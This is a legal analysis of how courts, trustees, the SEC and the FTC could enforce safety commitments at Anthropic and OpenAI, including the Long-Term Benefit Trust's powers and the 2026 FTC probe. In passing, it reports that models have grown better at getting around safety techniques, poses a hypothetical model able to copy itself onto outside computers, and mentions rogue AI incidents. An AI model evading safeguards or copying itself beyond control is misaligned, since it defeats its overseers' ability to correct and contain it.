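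Even a plaintiff with a strong case would struggle to stop the release. The MPower investors asked for a faster schedule, but the court refused 15 days after they sued and issued its decision nearly a year after the complaint. In that time an AI company would probably have replaced the model, so the most a judge could usefully order might be a proper review of the next one.

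## Who can enforce Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

To protect its mission, Anthropic relies more on the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) than on stockholder lawsuits. The trustees can replace some of Anthropic's directors without going to court. But if the trustees neglected their work, or the company tried to block them from using their powers, someone would need the right to sue.

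### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiary

Courts were traditionally wary of trusts that served a purpose rather than particular people. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English judge refused to uphold a gift for "objects of benevolence and liberality" because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Charitable trusts were an exception because the Crown could enforce them.

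Delaware removed this obstacle by statute. Under title 12, section 3556, a trust for a noncharitable purpose is valid if the purpose is possible to achieve. The trust document can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* who can enforce it. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. A judge would therefore have little reason to appoint anyone else, such as a safety organisation, to enforce it. Claude users and members of the public cannot enforce the trust, even though its purpose mentions humanity.

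An enforcer can ask a court to hold the trustees to the trust agreement but cannot run the trust or tell the trustees whom to elect.

### Whether an attorney general could step in

An attorney general could enforce the LTBT despite the agreement's list of enforcers by showing that it is a charitable trust. Courts look at a trust's purpose and not just its label, and the long-term benefit of humanity appears to be a charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general already represents humanity as the beneficiary of OpenAI's charity.

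The argument that the trust is charitable would probably fail, because a charitable trust generally has to serve only charitable purposes. The gift in *Morice* failed partly because "benevolence" covered more than charity. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees must ensure that the company balances the public benefit with stockholders' financial interests, and those interests are private. The trust also owns little that a state would normally protect, since its one share brings in no money and the trustees cannot sell it.

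An attorney general could reply that the power to choose directors at a company worth more than a trillion dollars is valuable in itself, as control of OpenAI was. No attorney general appears to have made this argument publicly. California's attorney general would find it harder to make than Delaware's, because a Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts.

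### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the trustees' power depends on how the classes' rights interact. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus and on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. "General votes" are votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

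| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the seven co-founders | One per share, but together no more than 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The LTBT | Only on the trust's directors | No |
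| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the Class F share will keep the founders in control of general votes however little stock they own. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so four could leave without ending the group's control.

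The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

Until then, the trust may be unable to replace a majority of the board without the founders' agreement. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. But the founders will probably control the committee that must approve the trust's choice for the seventh seat, and Ortutay reports that removing that director also requires the committee's consent. In a dispute with the founders, the trustees could replace three directors immediately but would have to negotiate over the seventh seat. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions, and that if they disagree with the directors "they may not be able to remove a majority".

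### Who can change or end the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

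The required supermajority was to rise over time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), the charter's threshold from November 2025 was 85 percent of all voting power, with an alternative route that required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock.

Anthropic then amended its charter in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

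The structure Anthropic adopted for its listing gives employees a role in overriding the trust. Mowshowitz's reading implies that the founders, with 50.1 percent voting control, cannot overrule the trust without employees' support. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Stokel-Walker describes the whole structure as very hard to change because several groups have to agree.

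How well the employee vote protects the trust depends on how independent employees are of management. They own stock, work for the founders and would probably hear management's side first. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt helped bring Sam Altman back within four days. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, especially in a dispute about safety, but OpenAI's experience suggests that staff are likely to support a popular chief executive against a board.

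### If the trustees neglect their task

The trustees might stop meeting, elect directors without checking their views on safety, or approve whatever the founders propose. Anthropic could sue them, but the board or the executives would normally make that decision, and they would have little reason to demand stricter oversight of themselves. They would be much more likely to sue trustees who interfered too much.

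A group of stockholders could also sue if it met the agreement's conditions on how much stock it held and for how long. But its members, like most stockholders who could sue under the balancing duty, would have little financial reason to do so.

Another trustee is the person most likely to act to protect the mission. Trust law generally lets one trustee sue another to stop a breach, and a fellow trustee would know what had happened. But trustees serve one-year terms and those in office choose the successors, so a dissenter might be replaced before a case got far.

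Whoever sued would then have to prove a breach, and the trust's broad purpose makes that hard. As with OpenAI's safety committee, a judge would probably defer to trustees who considered acting and decided not to, but might not excuse trustees who never considered it. The Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a breach. Damages are less likely, because Delaware lets trust agreements excuse trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct.

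### If the company ignores the trustees

The trustees are in a stronger position if the company violates their rights. The trust is a stockholder, and title 8, section 225 lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who is lawfully a director. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trust had elected, or tried to remove one, the trustees could get a fairly quick ruling.

Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If it withheld the safety tests for a new model on weak grounds, the trustees could sue for breach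 of that agreement.

But the trustees have no claim merely because the company rejects their advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. If the directors vote to release a model that the trustees asked the board to delay, the trustees can replace the directors they control, but they cannot sue over the disagreement alone.

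The trustees probably could not sue under the balancing duty either. Stockholders can bring that claim only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its public benefit fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. The trust owns one share, which has no market value. Although Anthropic created the trust to guard its mission, the trust therefore falls short of the minimum needed to sue unless larger stockholders join it.

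### Critics of the override and its designers

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that followed AI companies' safety practices, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not disclosed the percentages required, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to meet them. The trustees might also avoid upsetting stockholders simply because stockholders had this power. AI Lab Watch accepted that perhaps some group should have power over the trust, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

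Anthropic's prospectus partly answers this question by identifying the share classes and their powers. It shows that Amazon and Google mainly hold nonvoting stock, so they pose less of a threat to the trust than critics feared. Public shareholders have little influence, since the prospectus warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The people who can overrule the trust are now the company's founders and employees. This is an improvement for anyone who worried about profit-seeking investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wanted a check on Anthropic's management.

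The trust's designers defend the stockholders' override as a deliberate safeguard. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic called the LTBT an experiment in 2023 and wrote that such structures are rarely right on the first try. Concern about the trustees is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or hostile, and there might be no practical way to correct them without an override. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

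That argument justifies having an override, but not giving it to founders and employees. A court or a panel of outsiders could also remove trustees who abused their position. Giving the power to insiders makes most sense if the founders are more likely than the trustees to stay faithful to the mission. They may be, but then the trust adds little protection while the founders are in charge.

Only one of the five original trustees remains, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. At the end of October 2026, the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the original trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

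### If the trustees leave board seats empty for a year

The trust has left a board seat empty for several months. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May. According to loops, the seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. Kingston, a business ethics professor, judged that the trust had only "kinda" met its promise to elect a majority.

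If two of the three directors whom the trust elects by itself resigned and the trustees appointed nobody for a year, five directors would remain: three elected by the founders' votes, one elected by the trust, and the holder of the seventh seat. The founders' three would then be a majority and could approve a risky release on their own. On a full board, they would need a fourth vote.

Delaware's default rule lets directors elected by a class of stock fill vacancies in that class's seats, so the trust's one remaining director could fill the empty ones. The company's charter can change this rule. If that director also did nothing, or the charter did not allow it, somebody would have to sue. Anthropic's board would be an unlikely plaintiff, since its majority gains from the vacancies. Large stockholders could sue if they had held enough stock for long enough, but many would be content with the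 founders' control, so the remaining possible plaintiff is a dissenting trustee, if there is one.

The trustees' best defense would be that they were still looking for suitable directors, who must understand AI, have no serious conflicts of interest and be willing to take the job. Anthropic spent a year choosing the first trustees. Records of interviews and rejected candidates would probably defeat the claim against them. If the trustees had held no meetings and approached nobody, or had kept the seats empty as a favor to the founders, a judge could order them to fill the seats or remove them as trustees.

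A vacancy in the seventh seat would be harder to blame on the trustees, because the founders' committee might have refused every candidate they proposed. In that case, the trustees would have to sue the company and show that the committee had refused in bad faith.

Even a successful suit would not undo what the board did in the meantime. A board with empty seats can still act if enough directors attend, so the release of any model it approved that year would remain lawful.

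## The SEC and what companies tell investors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave the SEC much more power over what the company says. SEC rules prohibit false statements to investors and omissions that make a statement misleading, but they do not prohibit directors from openly neglecting the mission.

### Unfairness without deception

The Supreme Court held in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977) that Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main fraud rule, covers deception and manipulation, and it left "internal corporate mismanagement" to state law. Santa Fe owned 95 percent of a lumber company and used a Delaware procedure to buy out the remaining stockholders without their consent. It offered $150 a share, and the minority said the shares were worth at least $772. Santa Fe had told them how it reached its price, so their complaint was about unfairness, not deception.

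A dispute over releasing a model despite the safety staff's objections belongs in the Delaware Court of Chancery unless someone also misled investors. Plaintiffs sometimes argue that directors committed fraud by not disclosing their own mismanagement. Judges usually reject this argument because it would turn every breach of duty into a federal securities fraud case.

### Material facts and aspirations

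A false statement breaks the fraud rules only if it is material. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect, under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A 1 percent chance of an accident that would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, so even an unlikely AI disaster can be material.

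Broad statements of values rarely support a securities fraud claim. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal inquiry into his conduct, and investors sued because the company had promoted its high ethical standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in 2017 because a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably treat Anthropic's stated aim of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit the same way, since nobody could prove it false at any particular time.

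Concrete safety claims carry more legal risk than general ones. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about safety, which included published accident rates. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. An AI company takes little legal risk by saying it cares about safety, but it risks a lawsuit if it falsely says that an outside laboratory tests every model before release.

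### Private and public sales of shares

Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so OpenAI has been subject to it since it first took investors' money. In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the private shopping start-up Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases workers mostly made by hand. In September 2026 the SEC accused a New York fund adviser of misappropriating at least $1.27 million from private funds tied to OpenAI and SpaceX, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026). OpenAI was not a defendant.

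A private company must not lie to investors, but it can usually stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. A company that registers shares for public sale takes on duties to disclose information.

| Rule | When it applies | Who enforces it | What they must show about state of mind |
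|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Any purchase or sale of shares | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a) of the Securities Act | Any offer or sale of shares | The SEC; most courts allow no private suit | For two of its three parts, only carelessness |
| Section 11 of the same act | A registered offering | People whose shares came from the offering | Nothing for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving they took reasonable care |
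| Periodic reports | After registration | Mainly the SEC | Usually nothing |
| Exchange rules | After listing | The exchange, by delisting the company | Nothing |

Section 11 matters most when a company lists its shares. If the registration statement contained a material falsehood, an investor who bought shares at $83 that were worth $60 when the suit was filed could claim up to $23 a share without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic planned to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*, so its potential liability is very large.

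Insiders at public companies must also report their trades. A form published by the SEC (2026) shows that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised options at $1.299 a share on 27 November and sold the 830,000 shares for about $75 million. OpenAI's executives do not have to report their trades while the company stays private.

### How the SEC reviewed Anthropic's offering

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. SEC staff review such drafts for missing or unclear information and send the company written questions. The company responds by changing the text or explaining why no change is needed. The staff don't test models or interview safety researchers, and they have no power to reject an offering because the company is dangerous or badly governed.

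A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) notes. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and set its price range 15 days later. By law, a registration statement takes effect automatically after 20 days, but companies normally waive this so that SEC staff can finish their review. Anthropic did so on the cover of its filing.

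If a statement turns out to be false, the SEC can issue a stop order that suspends sales. But it has the most influence when a company is in a hurry to sell, because the company will usually add a paragraph rather than argue with the staff. The SEC publishes its letters no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

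### What controlled-company status removes

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent directors decide executives' pay and choose board nominees. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, may skip these rules but still needs an independent audit committee.

Anthropic calls itself a controlled company because its founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of general votes. The label fits awkwardly, since those votes do not count in electing the directors chosen by the trust, who are supposed to form the majority of the board. The trust may provide the independence that Nasdaq does not require of controlled companies, but Nasdaq's rules on board independence would not stop the trustees from choosing directors close to management. OpenAI Group would presumably also qualify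 as a controlled company if it listed under its present structure, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints its whole board.

### Warnings that inform investors and protect the company

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a major accident. It also warned that stockholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

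The registration rules also required Anthropic to disclose its trust agreement, which it had kept private for three years. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside stockholders who want to enforce the trust must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and keep it until the case ends. The founders' company has its own right to enforce the agreement. Investors and critics can now see how few people could sue over the trust, but disclosure doesn't increase that number.

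The same disclosures protect Anthropic. An investor who bought after reading that the founders control general votes cannot easily claim that Anthropic hid this. The prospectus also leaves open how directors will balance profit with the mission, so few of their decisions could contradict the prospectus. When OpenAI was raising private money, it gave investors in its for-profit arm an even blunter warning, advising them to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation".

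But warning that something could happen does not protect a company that knows it already has. Facebook told investors that misuse of user data could harm its business when, according to the plaintiffs, it knew the misuse had already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let their lawsuit proceed. An AI company would take the same risk if it warned that a model "could" evade its safeguards after one had done so. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which is safer because it describes something that has already happened.

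Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the lawyers have made the company's commitments easier to keep by reducing them, and an SEC focused on investors has little reason to object.

### OpenAI's filing and the SEC's inquiries

OpenAI has also begun the process of going public. On 8 June 2026 it said that it had recently submitted a confidential filing and that a listing "may be a while", according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. With the listing postponed, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes reports that it lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it expected. The fraud rules cover what OpenAI tells these investors, but the public may never see it.

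Forty-two state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI within days of its IPO filing (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The investigation concerns users' safety and data, and although the SEC is not running it, OpenAI would have to describe it in a public prospectus if it could seriously affect the business.

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors. The board had removed Sam Altman three months earlier, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Under *Santa Fe*, the SEC would have to show that investors received a false statement, for example during a share sale. Misleading the directors would not be enough for a securities case. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of charges against OpenAI or Altman, or of whether the inquiry had closed. The SEC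 often ends investigations without announcing it.

In a second complaint, in July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive any whistleblower award. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies, including private ones, to impede people who want to report to the agency. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing employees waive such awards. OpenAI said it had already removed clauses that stopped former employees from criticising it. No SEC penalty against OpenAI has become public.

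This rule may do more for governance than its small penalties suggest. Employees are usually the first to know that a safety committee has stopped meeting, and the SEC can pay them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions over $1 million. But it pays only for evidence of a securities violation, so an employee would have to connect the idle committee to something the company told investors.

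The SEC also has fewer people to follow up on such tips. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency's staff had shrunk by about 15 percent since the fiscal year began.

### Clauses that keep investors out of court

Private lawsuits make up a large part of securities enforcement, and most are class actions, in which many investors sue together. A company could avoid class actions with a clause requiring investors to take disputes to private arbitrators one at a time. For years the SEC's staff discouraged these clauses by being slow to clear offerings by companies that had them. In September 2025 the commission announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect its decision to let a registration take effect.

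Delaware moved the other way the same year, amending its corporation law so that stockholders must be able to bring claims about a company's affairs in at least one court in the state. Lawyers generally read this as a ban on compulsory arbitration of securities claims, although a company could argue that federal arbitration law overrides it. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware companies. News coverage of Anthropic's prospectus has not reported an arbitration clause, and OpenAI has not yet published the terms on which it would list. Either company could reincorporate in a state with rules more favorable to companies if its stockholders agreed.

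### If a company promises to pause and does not

Suppose an AI company states in its prospectus that it will stop training any model able to copy itself onto outside computers until an independent laboratory has approved its safeguards. A year after the listing, tests show that one of its models can do this. A rival is about to launch, and the chief executive continues the training without telling investors.

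The broken promise does not by itself make the prospectus false. Section 11 liability depends on whether the statement was true when the registration took effect, and a promise was true then if the company meant it. Investors would need evidence from before the listing that it did not, such as a board paper planning to continue training whatever the tests found. If the company meant the promise and later changed its mind under pressure, the claim would fail.

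The company's statements after the test are more useful to the SEC. If its next quarterly report repeats that it pauses at the threshold, and the executives who signed the report know the test results, the statement is false and Rule 10b-5 applies. The SEC could probably show materiality without much difficulty. Sharma suggests that companies calculate what a 90-day delay would cost in computing bills and customer obligations, and at a leading developer that could be billions of dollars.

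Private investors would also have to show that the deception cost them money, but continuing the training may have raised the share price. Their claim becomes valuable only if the truth comes out and the price falls, perhaps after an accident. The SEC does not have to prove any loss.

If the SEC won, it could obtain a fine, an order against further false statements, and perhaps a ban on the chief executive running a listed company. None of these would stop the training. The company could comply with the order by telling investors that it no longer promises to pause, and then train the next model without breaking securities law.

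Anthropic has promised less than this imaginary company. It told investors that it makes decisions about models case by case and that its assessments "may" lead it to delay or withhold one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the public document that ties safety measures to what its models can do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that a pause was only "implicit" in the original version, and that Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not match them, although some have read the policy as a commitment to pause.

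Sharma points to a firmer term in Anthropic's current policy, which requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because rivals' systems already pose similar risks. If Anthropic told investors that it follows this procedure and the chief executive skipped the trustees' vote, the SEC would have a much easier case than one about a pause, because it could check whether the vote took place without deciding whether the model was safe.

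## The FTC and deceptive safety promises

The FTC can act on safety promises that companies make to customers, including those that never appear in a prospectus. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Only the agency can sue under section 5. Customers can complain to it but cannot force it to bring a case.

### When a safety promise is deceptive

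The FTC (1983) explained in a letter to Congress the test for deception that it still uses. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was fooled. It also does not have to prove intent, which makes its task easier than the SEC's under Rule 10b-5.

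A mission statement would rarely count as deceptive under this test, and it rarely supports a securities fraud claim either. The FTC generally accepts honest opinions and ignores exaggerations that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. Even if a company's leaders privately did not believe in their mission, the FTC would need to show that the claim influenced customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's charter.

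A specific safety policy is a much better target, because the FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims when they make them, so a developer that advertises a model as unable to help build a biological weapon should already have tests to support that.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairly specific promise in September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its safety practices. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise and argues that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. That may be right, but it would not make the promise deceptive, because Amodei offered evaluators access, not a veto. Anthropic has since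 given six METR employees equipment, workspace and internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Anthropic ended the access but kept advertising it to business customers, the FTC could use account records to prove the claim false.

Voluntary pledges can become enforceable in the same way. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a safety accord at the White House. Nobody can enforce the accord as a contract, but if a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency has brought dozens of similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary data protection schemes between the United States and Europe.

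### When a practice is unfair

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even if they mislead no one. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC use this unfairness test against a hotel group whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details. The FTC could make a similar argument about an AI company whose poor safeguards let criminals use its model against people's bank accounts. But that case would concern harm from the product. If directors ignored their safety committee and nobody was hurt or likely to be hurt, their conduct would not be unfair under the test, even if it clearly broke the company's own rules.

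### The limit on nonprofits

The FTC Act covers a corporation only if it carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members". In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the act covered a nonprofit association of some 19,000 dentists because its members' financial gains were direct and obvious. The association gave them cheaper insurance and financing, and marketed and lobbied for them. The Court added that a "proximate relation to lucre must appear", and that a body devoted only to professional education might fall outside the act.

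The FTC Act clearly covers OpenAI Group PBC because the company has stockholders who expect a return. The Act also covers Anthropic, and being a public benefit corporation does not exempt either company.

The OpenAI Foundation is probably outside the FTC Act because it has no members and must use its wealth for its charitable purpose. The FTC could cite the Foundation's large shareholding as a sign of profit, but in *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969) an appeals court refused to let the agency regulate genuine nonprofits merely because they took in more than they spent. The FTC does sue sham charities. In 2015 it joined all 50 states in a case against four cancer charities whose donations had mostly enriched insiders and fundraisers. Nothing publicly known about the Foundation suggests similar abuse.

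The FTC can pursue the company that sells ChatGPT, but probably not the charity whose directors are supposed to control it. It probably can't pursue Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust either, because the trust does not carry on business for profit.

METR is a harder case than the Foundation because a favourable METR evaluation could help a profit-making company sell its model. But AI companies are not METR's members, and METR does not exist to raise their earnings, whereas the dental association existed to help dentists. A court would probably see any commercial benefit as too indirect. The FTC would have a better argument if AI companies controlled METR or paid it to produce favourable reports.

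Even so, METR may have to answer the FTC's questions. In a consumer protection case, the FTC can demand evidence from any person or organisation likely to have relevant material, including those it could not sue.

### The tools, from questions to court orders

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can require companies to answer written questions about their organisation, conduct and management, even if it suspects no violation (FTC, 2025). It can then publish a study based on the answers. Of the FTC's powers, this one comes closest to overseeing governance, because the FTC could ask an AI company how often its safety committee meets and who can overrule it. But it cannot use a study to order the company to change anything.

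If the FTC suspects a violation of consumer law, it can issue a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena. The recipient may have to produce documents, answer questions in writing or testify. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

When the commission has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. Most companies settle by accepting an order, usually for 20 years, without admitting liability. A company that contests the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to the commission and after that to a federal appeals court. Orders must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order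 did not state clearly enough what the laboratory had to do. An order telling an AI company to govern itself responsibly would be too vague for the same reason.

Under section 13(b), the FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to. This is the fastest way to stop a false advertisement. To stop the release of a model, the agency would have to show that the release itself would be unfair or deceptive.

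### Why a first violation rarely costs money

For years the FTC also used section 13(b) to recover money, including a $1.27 billion award against Scott Tucker, who ran a deceptive payday lending business. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award because the section mentions only injunctions, which govern future conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) notes that section 13(b) had been the agency's main way to get money for first violations.

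The remaining route under section 5 is slow because the FTC must first win a final administrative order and any appeals. It can then sue for compensation under section 19, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Fines are easier to get if the company broke a specific rule, such as those on children's data, but no FTC rule covers AI safety policies. A company may still agree to pay as part of a settlement.

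A company that breaks an existing order faces much greater risk, since a court can fine it more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine. In 2019, after the agency accused it of breaking that settlement, it paid $5 billion. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members could be dismissed only by a supermajority of directors. The FTC can therefore require governance changes as part of a remedy, though it imposed these on Facebook only after a second case.

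### Earlier inquiries into AI companies

In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. The agency asked about data security and about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. No public charges followed.

The FTC published a staff report in January 2025 on the partnerships that tied Microsoft to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to Anthropic. The FTC gathered the evidence under section 6(b), and the report described rights that the investors had obtained over the AI companies, including some control over their decisions. In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, asking how they test and monitor companion chatbots and protect children. Neither study was about whether a company was keeping to its mission.

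### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency normally keeps investigations secret but can disclose one in the public interest. It opened this one in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. According to Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, an FTC official said that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, started it before the Hugging Face attack became public in July. But the same official said it started "a few weeks ago", which does not fit well with a date before late July.

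The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which investigators would compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

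On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency would not name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs models.

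News reports differ on whether the FTC is investigating METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it among the organisations under investigation, while CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to ask it for information. METR is more likely to be a witness than a target, because the FTC has limited authority over nonprofits and METR knows the companies' models. The FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later, and by early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that METR had received one.

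The FTC has not published the demands or identified any promise that it thinks a company broke. It is unclear whether the agency has asked about the OpenAI Foundation or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No charges had become public by early December.

### Staff and attitude

Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the FTC had started that fiscal year with about 1,315 staff and expected to shrink to about 1,100. Those staff handle competition cases as well as consumer protection across most of the economy, so only a small part of them could work on AI companies' safety claims.

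The FTC's attitude toward AI companies has shifted. In 2025 it continued to pursue companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. Workado, for example, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but testing found it was 53 percent accurate. In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that it burdened innovation. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the 2026 investigation as the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

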